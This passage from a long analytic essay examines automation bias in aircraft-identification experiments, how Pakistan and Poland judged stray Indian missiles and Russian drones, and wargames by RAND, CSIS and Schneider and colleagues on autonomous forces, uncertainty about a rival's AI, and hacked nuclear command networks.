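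Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

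Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In a statistical model of the rounds with AI advice, the figure was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, which it was about half the time. The figures are therefore a better measure of how easily AI advice sways people than of how often it misleads them.

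Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice less often than those who got none right (18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent). People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the AI had completed its testing. Evidence of reliability may therefore do little to persuade the most sceptical operators.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after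 adjusting for differences between the groups.

This is encouraging evidence that military training might reduce automation bias, but other differences between the cadets and the civilians could explain part of the gap. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when AI was less familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

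Both groups also rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and Kahn and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The figure probably exaggerates distrust. For the civilians, the analysis covers 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice, about as many as the design would produce in total (roughly 1,560), so it seems to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Anyone who kept a correct answer in those rounds would count as having rejected good advice.

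The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. The advice was no more accurate under that description, and the cadets had no way to find this out, but Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of well-judged trust. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a similar problem, because they had been trained to regard the system as reliable and had a minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures can instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm too much, and they hold senior levels of the military, not the operator, responsible when this happens.

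More reliable machines can also make crews less watchful. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, was wary in 1983 partly because his satellites were new and he did not yet trust them.

An owner that overlooks this effect will underestimate its own risk. Suppose a machine raises a false alarm in one encounter in 100 and its crew catches half of these false alarms, so one encounter in 200 ends in a mistaken shot. Engineers then make the machine ten times more accurate. If the crew still caught half the false alarms, the rate of mistaken shots would fall to one in 2,000. But if the crew has stopped checking, the rate is one in 1,000, twice what the owner expects.

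### Running the same crisis thousands of times

Engineers can return a learned system to the same starting state and run it through a simulated crisis thousands of times, as researchers have begun to do on a smaller scale with language models. Nobody can do this with a human commander. If Captain Rogers had been put through the same seven minutes 30,000 times, he would have remembered the earlier attempts. The crew of the *Vincennes* carried out three exercises on the rules of engagement before the ship went to the Gulf.

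Simulation could probably have exposed part of the problem that killed the Tornado's crew. If engineers had fed the flight paths of returning aircraft into Patriot's software with IFF switched off, they would probably have found that it classified some of them as anti-radiation missiles. They could also have split the rare failure into more common steps. Suppose IFF fails on one flight in 100, one flight path in 100 fits the criteria for a missile, and a crew fires half the time when both happen. These invented figures imply one mistaken shot in 20,000 flights, close to the actual rate in Iraq. Engineers could estimate the probability of each step from hundreds or a few thousand trials, instead of the tens of thousands needed to observe the whole failure.

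Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if the steps are independent. In Kuwait they may not have been, because one late shipment of communications equipment may have removed two safeguards. Without the equipment, the battery could not see the wider air picture, and the board of inquiry thought its absence might also have made it harder for the battery to get the second set of IFF codes.

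Running more simulations does not reveal failures caused by something the simulation leaves out. Suppose a system gets through ten million simulated crises without a failure. For crises like the simulated ones, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in ten million. But if one real crisis in 100 contains something that the simulation lacks, and the system fails in half of those, its true failure rate is at least one in 200. The people who share control of a partially autonomous system are much harder to simulate than its software.

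Simulation is more useful for comparing systems than for putting a number on the risk. After retraining, engineers can run the old and new versions through the same cases and see which fires more readily. They can also check whether the system is much more likely to fire during an incursion than when the border is quiet. Deterrence depends on this gap between conditional and baseline risk. Such tests may give an owner a better understanding of its software than it has of its own officers.

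The rival learns the results of the owner's simulations only if the owner shares them, and even then it may suspect that the owner chose easy scenarios. The owner may also misjudge the risk. After ten million simulated runs without a failure, a government could honestly assure its rival that the system is safe, and press harder in a crisis because it believes this, when the danger lies in a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

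## How states judged stray missiles and drones

Rivals rarely see each other's test results, but they sometimes see each other's weapons go astray. A state that finds a foreign missile or drone in its airspace has to judge, sometimes within minutes, whether it malfunctioned or was sent on purpose. Pakistan had to make this judgment in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistani territory, as did Poland in September 2025, when Russian drones crossed its border.

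These weapons were automated to different degrees, and no public evidence shows that machine-learning software chose their courses. People launch India's BrahMos missile, which then follows a programmed route. The Russian drones mostly use satellite navigation to fly to preset coordinates. A foreign air force has a fair idea of how such weapons work, but it would not have one for a machine-learning system.

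### An Indian missile in Pakistan

*Flying Under The Radar* (Federation of American Scientists, 2022) sets out the precise times Pakistan published for the missile's flight. The table lists these and the main events that followed, in Pakistani time.

| Date and time (2022) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar picks up the missile over India |
| 18:46:45 | The missile crosses the border |
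| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the city of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |
| 10 March | Pakistan's military describes the flight to journalists |
| 11 March | India acknowledges the launch and blames a technical malfunction |
| 12 March | Pakistan demands a joint investigation |
| 14 March, 13:00 | Pakistani air bases reportedly come off alert |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers |

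Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile all the way from its launch point near Sirsa, in northern India. Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away, which the Federation of American Scientists thought more likely because Ambala has a known BrahMos base. At the reported speed of two and a half to three times the speed of sound, the missile would have covered that distance in a little over three minutes. If the Indian account is right, Pakistan missed about a third of the flight and either did not know this or did not admit it.

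Pakistan also could not easily tell what the missile was carrying. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but Pakistan believes that it can also carry a nuclear warhead. A military spokesman said the next day that the missile was "certainly unarmed" (Dawn, 2022). Unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) said that it had not armed itself because it never reached its destination. If they were right, it may have had a warhead on board.

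India could have settled some of this by calling Pakistan, but according to Bloomberg's sources, it did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders, and air force officials concentrated on shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches. A 1991 agreement obliges each country to tell the other's air force without delay about an accidental airspace violation. *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, by the political scientist Christopher Clary in War on the Rocks, suggests that India may have stayed silent because it hoped Pakistan would not notice or because it did not know where the missile had gone. India's defence minister later told parliament that the government had learned only afterwards that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but he did not say how long afterwards.

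India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Four days later the defence minister did not mention a malfunction and spoke instead of reviewing procedures, which officers interviewed by The Wire (2022) took as a hint of human error. India had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, because in January it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

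Later evidence supports human error. In a court filing reported by The Economic Times, the Indian Air Force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box before moving the launcher by road. One of the dismissed officers alleged others had overridden on-screen safety warnings, including a conspicuous red one about firing a live weapon. The air force denied his charge against a senior officer and said he had been in the launcher himself.

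Pakistan had none of this information in March 2022 and found India's first explanation inadequate. In *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022), Pakistan's government asked whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, whether "rogue elements" had handled this one, and why it had not destroyed itself. Outside experts disagreed about whether it could have. The Federation of American Scientists thought the BrahMos had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could have stopped it after launch. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian security, told South Asian Voices (2022) that the crew would have had a self-destruct option and ample time to use it. If O'Donnell was right, the crew's failure to use it gave Pakistan a reason to doubt that the launch was an accident.

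### Why Pakistan held back

Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but stopped because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Clary cited media accounts that Pakistan had considered retaliating until it inspected the crash site and found no meaningful damage. Pakistan has not confirmed either version. The missile came down less than four minutes after crossing the border, so Pakistan probably made any decision to hold back after the crash, when it could see how little harm the missile had done.

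O'Donnell listed other signs of an accident. India had launched one missile instead of dozens, its forces were not moving, and there was no unusual radio traffic. He also thought Pakistan might have watched the launch site closely enough to see that the missile had no warhead. That is doubtful if the missile was launched from Ambala, because Pakistan named a different launch site.

The calm between the two countries probably mattered as much as the clues. Suppose the clues were 20 times more likely after an accident than after an attack. Officers who had thought the two equally likely would then put the chance of an attack at about 5 per cent, while officers who had thought an attack 20 times more likely than an accident would put it at 50 per cent. In the crisis of February 2019, when Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, India reportedly threatened to fire missiles if Pakistan did not return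 him unharmed. A single stray missile at that point would have looked like India carrying out its threat. The Indian government later said that the misfire could have led to a "situation of war", according to The Independent's *India's government says missile misfire in Pakistan could have led to war*.

Pakistan's failure to shoot the missile down is weaker evidence of restraint, because Pakistan may have been unable to hit it. Pakistani officers said that peacetime procedures differ from wartime ones, but experts cited by The Wire put the range of the country's newest air-defence system against cruise missiles at only about 25 kilometres.

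Pakistan halted military and civilian flights for nearly six hours. It also reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert for three days after India had called the launch an accident. If the report is accurate, Pakistan accepted India's explanation enough not to retaliate but remained wary.

### Drones over Poland

Shortly before midnight on 9 September 2025, drones began to enter Poland during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. They kept coming for about seven hours, and some reached central and northern Poland. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, initially reported 19 violations of Polish airspace, and later counts were above 30 drones. The drones carried no explosives. Polish and Dutch fighters took off with support from an Italian radar aircraft, and NATO forces shot down up to four drones.

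Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member that feels threatened call for consultations. It did not invoke Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. On 12 September NATO began Operation Eastern Sentry, which strengthened air defences along its eastern border. The alliance could take these steps without agreeing on why the drones had entered Poland.

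Tusk and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said Russia had sent the drones deliberately. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Polish territory. The Belarusian military blamed electronic jamming, which can make a drone lose its satellite navigation and drift off course. President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly contradicted him.

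The number of drones that entered Poland is the most obvious evidence against separate faults. Suppose Russia launched 400 drones that night and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland. On average, about four would do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be below one in ten million. A high number is therefore good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be either an order or jamming, which can push many drones off course at once.

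The drones' route fits a deliberate probe somewhat better than an accident. Tusk said that many had flown in directly from Belarus, whereas earlier strays had come through Ukraine. But Belarus warned Poland during the night that drones were heading its way, and the head of the Polish armed forces, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed that the warning had helped. Belarus is a close ally of Russia and would have had little reason to warn Poland if it were helping with a secret probe, unless it wanted the incursion to look accidental. The lack of explosives is consistent with either explanation. Russia regularly mixes cheap decoys into its attacks on Ukraine, and decoys would also suit a probe meant to test NATO's reactions without killing anyone.

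Deliberate probing seems more likely than a series of individual malfunctions, but the public evidence does not rule out jamming. Even physical damage can be blamed on the wrong weapon. Early reports said a drone had wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki, but a Polish minister later said that a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft had probably hit it.

### Strays from a friendly country

An accident is easier to recognise when the weapon's owner had no motive to attack. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. Poland did not retaliate against Ukraine, so even a fatal accident need not lead to fighting if the state that suffers it trusts the weapon's owner.

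In March and May 2026, several Ukrainian or suspected Ukrainian drones entered the Baltic states and Finland during Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil ports. One came down in Lithuania on 23 March, and others crashed in Latvia and Estonia two days later. Ukraine depends on these countries' support, so it had no reason to probe their defences. The incidents show that long-range drones can reach NATO territory without anyone intending it. This makes Russian claims of accident somewhat more believable, but it does not explain how a whole group of drones could stray there in one night.

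Poland faced the same question again in November 2026. On 20 November its defence minister accused Russia of a "provocation" after three objects, probably two missiles and a drone, crossed the border (The Moscow Times, *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations*, 2026). Three days later another Russian drone entered Poland. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that commanders authorised a shootdown but held fire as the drone turned east. The Polish command said it wanted to avoid endangering civilians (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine*, 2026). The commanders could weigh the drone's course and the danger to civilians without knowing why it had come.

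### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Shooting down a stray drone is also less dangerous if its owner is unlikely to retaliate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) starts from two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

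To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, which a pilot flies from the ground. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

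| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Main alternatives | Diplomatic protest, threat of sanctions, fighter escorts, show of force | None chosen in place of strikes |
| Planned to enter Katunia for wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had a one in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed games. For such a small experiment, this is reasonable evidence that the type of aircraft affected the choice. In discussion, one team that had lost a drone agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a drone also joked about sending Katunia the bill, while those who had lost a crew spoke of recovering the bodies as a duty.

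The loss of the crewed plane always killed four people, so the wargames cannot show whether the deaths or the presence of a crew made the difference. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American military officers helps separate the two effects. It varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a pilot, and whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose a response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

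The restraint has limits. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and one threatened force if Katunia attacked again. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, Trump approved airstrikes and then cancelled them. He said the strikes would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and the United States used a cyberattack instead. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a drone because they expected little retaliation. Drones may therefore make shootdowns more common but each one less likely to escalate.

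These results concern a state that loses an aircraft and knows that the other side fired on purpose. Pakistan and Poland were on the receiving end and had to guess the sender's intention. The experiments help explain why Poland could fire on the drones at an acceptable risk, since the drones had no crew to kill. But drones can still kill people in the country they enter, and the experiments do not show how Poland would have reacted if these had.

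### Malfunction as an excuse and as cover

A claim of malfunction can give both sides a way out of a crisis. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian air-defence system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet with politicians on board. Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have failed, which nobody can check, and Turkey demands American military action. Leys argues that the United States could accept the excuse whether or not it was true, and call for inspections or a withdrawal instead of striking Russian forces. Retaliation seems less necessary after an accident, and excusing an accident harms a leader less than appearing to tolerate an attack.

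But Leys also describes a case in which the same uncertainty makes matters worse. An American autonomous aircraft fires on a Chinese air-defence system, and the clash destroys both machines and the records that might explain it. Each government accuses the other of starting the fight, and war follows. Leys does not say exactly what separates the two outcomes, but in the first case the United States wants to avoid a war and has lost none of its people. The excuse works mainly for governments already looking for a reason to hold back, as Pakistan may have been in 2022.

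The same excuse can protect a state that sends weapons on purpose to see how a rival's radars and commanders react. A weapon that often strays by accident gives more cover for this than a reliable one. Suppose genuine strays cross a border twice a year, and the receiving state thinks punishing an accident is four times as bad as letting a deliberate incursion pass. If it cannot tell them apart, it does better to excuse them all as long as fewer than four in five are deliberate. The sender could then add up to eight deliberate incursions a year without making punishment worthwhile. With ten genuine strays a year, it could add up to 40.

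The receiving state can reduce this advantage by responding in ways that do not depend on the sender's intention. Poland can shoot down a drone over its own territory whether Russia sent it there or lost control of it, and NATO started Eastern Sentry while its members still disagreed about the cause. Such measures make probing less useful without punishing Russia for what may have been an accident. They also carry risks, since a missile fired in defence probably hit the house in Wyryki.

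Blaming a malfunction also hurts the weapon's owner if the rival believes the excuse, because the rival should then raise its estimate of the baseline risk. A higher estimate makes a first strike more tempting without giving the rival any new reason to obey a threat. India had some reason to blame its officers instead of the missile, since it could dismiss the officers and change its procedures. Pakistan rejected that distinction in August 2022, saying that individual human error could not cover up "systemic loopholes", and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

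Learned software would make a claim of malfunction harder to test. Researchers who simulate crises with language models can tell the owner that a strike was an accident and hide this from the opponent, but in a real crisis the owner may not know whether it was an accident. India's investigators questioned 16 witnesses and traced the launch to connectors that somebody had left attached. Investigators of a learned system might recover its records and rerun the same situation without finding a comparable cause. The owner could then say truthfully that it had not intended the attack and did not know why it had happened, but its rival would have no more reason to believe this than to believe a lie.

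## Wargames with autonomous forces and unknown AI capabilities

Few real incidents show how leaders would behave if both sides in a crisis relied heavily on autonomous forces, so researchers have used wargames to study this. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game imagined a future in which China is the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause a crisis to escalate at that speed too.

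### How the RAND game escalated

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the moves in December 2020:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advises Chinese commanders. This has little effect, because China's carriers are not very modern.
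2. The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watches.
3. On instructions from its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan start hunting the submarines, China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
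5. The United States and Japan decide that China has gone too far and sink a crewed Chinese submarine. These are the first deaths.
6. China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets take casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory.

The American players said that they would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, however, no step depends on a machine acting before a person could stop it. The blockade confused the Americans because they did not know the AI's objective, and the submarine sank because people had decided to attack it. Speed may have mattered within individual moves, but these events are better evidence that rivals misread moves directed by a machine.

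The players also misjudged the risk of attacking uncrewed targets. Sinking an empty ship may have seemed low-risk to China, but it prompted the deployment of the forces that later killed a Chinese crew. Wong's team had wondered before the game whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The first deaths, she said, "really raised the temperature". Lin-Greenberg's players had also tolerated the loss of a single drone, but the RAND game suggests that this tolerance may not last through repeated losses.

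RAND concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and the forces in harm's way are mostly machines, as on the American and Japanese side. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in harm's way, as on the Chinese side. A drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. One game cannot establish a general rule, because different players might have behaved differently with the same forces.

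### Autonomy settings as signals

According to RAND, players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and commitment. A state that sets its missile defences to fire by themselves gives up part of its last clear chance to avoid a clash.

It is hard to tell whether the signal worked at the Senkakus. China may not have noticed the setting, may have noticed it but thought it unimportant, or may have fully understood it and kept its distance. In each case China would have watched the exercise and done nothing, so its inaction does not show what it believed.

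At sea, a rival would have trouble telling whether a warship's missile defences wait for approval before firing, because the ship looks much the same from outside either way. Its owner can announce a change of setting, but the announcement takes almost no effort and the crew can switch back at any moment. This is a harder case than the laboratory games with noisy observation, in which the follower received a signal that was usually right. A rival could test the setting by flying something towards the ship, but that might start the clash that both sides want to avoid.

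RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that a rival can see a crewed ship and easily imagine how a government would react to losing it. But RAND added that other states may not interpret a switch from crewed to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment, so the advantage of a crew is uncertain.

A rival that believes the announcement must still work out which of its own actions have become more dangerous. Autonomous missile defence threatens missiles and anything the software mistakes for one. It therefore adds risk for a Chinese pilot near the Senkakus, who cannot know which flight paths the software would misread, just as the crew of the British Tornado could not in 2003. China's next move in the game was a blockade, and autonomous missile defence adds no risk for a destroyer blockading a port somewhere else.

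A signal may also have to pass through the rival's software before it reaches a leader. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. If a state switched its missile defences back to manual to show restraint, the rival's system might not register the change.

### When players did not know the rival's AI

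In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reports on two exercises in early 2023 that directly varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which has a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Their rival, Purple State, has a territorial dispute with Orange State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

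CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it to make decisions. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which followed a script that had Purple escalate no matter what the players did. The players did not know about the script.

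| Round | What Purple did | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began a crisis with Orange State | No significant difference in the type or strength of response |
| 2 | Hit an Orange airfield and naval base with cruise missiles, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers | No significant difference in the nuclear risk players expected |
| 3 | Struck Orange and Green widely, including Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Uninformed players chose significantly stronger conventional strikes, but did not expect a significantly different nuclear risk |

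In the first round, each player picked three measures from a menu of 24, graded from 1 for the mildest to 6 for the strongest. The average strength was similar for informed and uninformed players, but the informed players chose more measures at level 1 (ten, compared with four) and fewer at level 3. They chose 14 level 3 measures, or 36 per cent of their choices, while the uninformed players chose 23, or 60 per cent. The informed players assumed that Purple's AI would detect a weak signal. CSIS interpreted the uninformed players' choices as attempts to test what Purple could do and how determined it was.

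This pattern is suggestive at best. If all the choices were independent, a gap as large as the one at level 3 would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. The actual probability is probably higher, because each player made three choices after a group discussion, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels.

In discussion, the uninformed players emphasized diplomacy more, to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. They also wanted more surveillance, to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread their intentions. Some worried that surveillance would push Purple into deploying forces, but the group thought the information was worth that risk. Their choices only partly match this account. The mildest measures available were mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering, and the uninformed group chose fewer of them. They may have preferred stronger forms of diplomacy.

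The informed players also worried, though only slightly, that Purple's automated warning system might misclassify extra surveillance as preparation to attack. They reasoned that a system built from past events would have been trained on many examples of surveillance and very few of war. CSIS agreed but noted that this depends on the training data.

The training data could greatly affect a system's estimate of the risk of attack. Suppose a surge in surveillance is 20 times as likely just before an attack as at other times. If the system's initial estimate of the chance of an attack were one in 10,000, the surge would raise it to about 0.2 per cent. But real attacks are so rare that engineers might train the system on simulations, half of which end in an attack. Unless they corrected for this, the same surge would raise its estimate to about 95 per cent. If nothing like the surge had happened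 before, Green could not tell which kind of system it faced by watching it in peacetime.

### Harder strikes in the dark

After fighting began, CSIS asked the players which part of Purple's military network they would attack. Informed players wanted to disrupt the part that supports decisions, to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. They were warier of hitting large data centres, which often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons because they did not know how Purple made its decisions. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving even worse advice.

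These differences in targeting were not statistically significant, but the players' reasoning is relevant to any system like Perimeter. CSIS warned that blinding a rival might trigger a dead hand, even if the attacker only meant to slow the war.

In the third round, the informed players chose limited strikes. They spoke of signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and wanted to leave a way out. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a heavy conventional strike intended to persuade Purple to stop. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after conventional fighting has begun.

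The uninformed players used more force but did not expect a significantly greater risk of nuclear war. If more force brings more nuclear risk, as in Powell's model, they may have been overconfident. Schram's model offers some support for their strategy, because a war that ends quickly leaves less time for an accident. But that helps only if greater force ends the war, and Purple's script did not allow it to give in.

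CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and only the difference in the strength of third-round strikes was statistically significant. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 per cent. The players also talked to each other before choosing, so one persuasive advocate of a heavy strike could have swayed a whole room, and with two exercises and two groups there were at most four rooms. The claim about intelligence gaps is plausible but needs a larger test.

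The null results are no more reliable. Suppose that 60 per cent of uninformed officials would choose a forceful response in the first round, but only 30 per cent of informed ones. With 14 or 15 people in each group, an experiment would find a significant difference at best about a third of the time, so a null result would be the most likely outcome even though ignorance doubled the share of forceful responses.

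CSIS nonetheless used the first-round result to argue against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The games could not have tested that view with any number of players, because both groups faced a rival with AI. A test would need a third group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS itself recommended adding. The informed players were also told that the two sides' AI was roughly balanced. Players who knew that Purple's AI was far ahead might have been more aggressive than players who knew nothing about it.

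CSIS scripted Purple's actions to make the two groups comparable, so Purple could not misread a signal or be reassured by one. The games therefore measured how people act when they don't know what a rival's AI can do, but not whether the rival would have understood those actions.

### Hackers, confidence and nuclear use

A much larger set of games dealt with doubt about a state's own systems. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons and order their use. Over two years, 580 people played in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

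The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had an exploit for hacking the neighbour's nuclear command network. Their briefing said it would probably work and would stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Other teams learned that the neighbour could use the same kind of exploit against them. The remaining teams had both the exploit and this vulnerability, or had neither.

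| Team's condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team struck early out of fear that it would lose the ability to retaliate, although many theorists had predicted that states would do this. About nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario (9 per cent of games), and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance that all nine of nine such teams would have one is about one in 500. This is far stronger statistical evidence than anything in the CSIS games.

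Schneider and colleagues attributed the result to overconfidence. The games show that the exploit made teams bolder, but nobody ruled on whether the hack would have worked, so they cannot show that the teams' confidence was misplaced. The teams had some reason for confidence, since they had been told that the exploit had a high probability of success. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that such a powerful exploit is unlikely in practice unless a state's command network is highly centralised and has few backups. They chose an extreme case so that they could rule out a large role for weaker exploits if even this one had no effect.

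An exploit does not have to be very reliable to undermine an automated threat. In the worked model, crossing the line raises the rival's risk from 1 to 8 per cent, and the rival holds back only if the increase is more than five points. Suppose the rival has an exploit that would disable the machine completely if it worked. It would cross if it thought the exploit had more than about a 29 per cent chance of success, because the increase would then be less than five points. If the true chance were only 10 per cent, the increase would be 6.3 points and crossing would be a mistake.

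### Teams that built their own dead hands

Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Among vulnerable teams without an exploit of their own, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had led to nuclear restraint. One player reported doubts about whether their side's nuclear deterrent was real.

But many vulnerable teams also looked for ways to retaliate without the network. They gave lower-level commanders advance authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another planned to bring its command network to "an autonomous level". These teams accepted a greater risk of accidental launch to make sure they could retaliate. Schneider and colleagues considered this the second main danger in their results, after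 the boldness that came with an exploit.

Some teams intended these steps as a threat. In the first scenario, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told lower commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Its plan ended with the words "inform Other State of this", so unlike the builders of Perimeter, this team meant to announce its threat.

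The order also makes clear to the neighbour which act to avoid, which a learned trigger might not do. The order is still dangerous because a commander who loses contact with the capital has to decide whether the cause is a hack, a broken cable or a software fault. The hack in the game was meant to be hard to trace, so a real attack and an innocent failure could look alike. So the order raises both the baseline risk and the conditional risk.

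In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, Jacquelyn Schneider said she had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war. In her games, uncertainty confused people, made them anxious and slowed them down, while new capabilities made them confident. She now worries more about misplaced certainty, and thinks developers are designing AI in a way that encourages it.

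Schneider recalled watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack as a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. The first time a track moved south, she thought war had begun. A more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to fail that way. She could then distrust one part of the picture and believe the rest. With today's many sensors, she said, she would have to believe all of the picture or none of it.

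Schneider's findings may differ from those of CSIS because the players were uncertain about different things. People who doubt that their own weapons will work have a reason to avoid a fight, while people already fighting may see a reason to hit harder if they do not know how fast or how well the enemy's machines can respond. Neither set of games tested the two kinds of doubt together, although a state with an opaque automated system could easily face both.

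The games also differ from a real crisis. Only 16 per cent of Schneider's players said they had nuclear expertise, and the teams had about three hours for both scenarios. More importantly, they had no live opponent, so the team that planned to tell its neighbour about the new launch orders never learned whether the neighbour would have believed the message, backed away, or attacked the lower commanders first.

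## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

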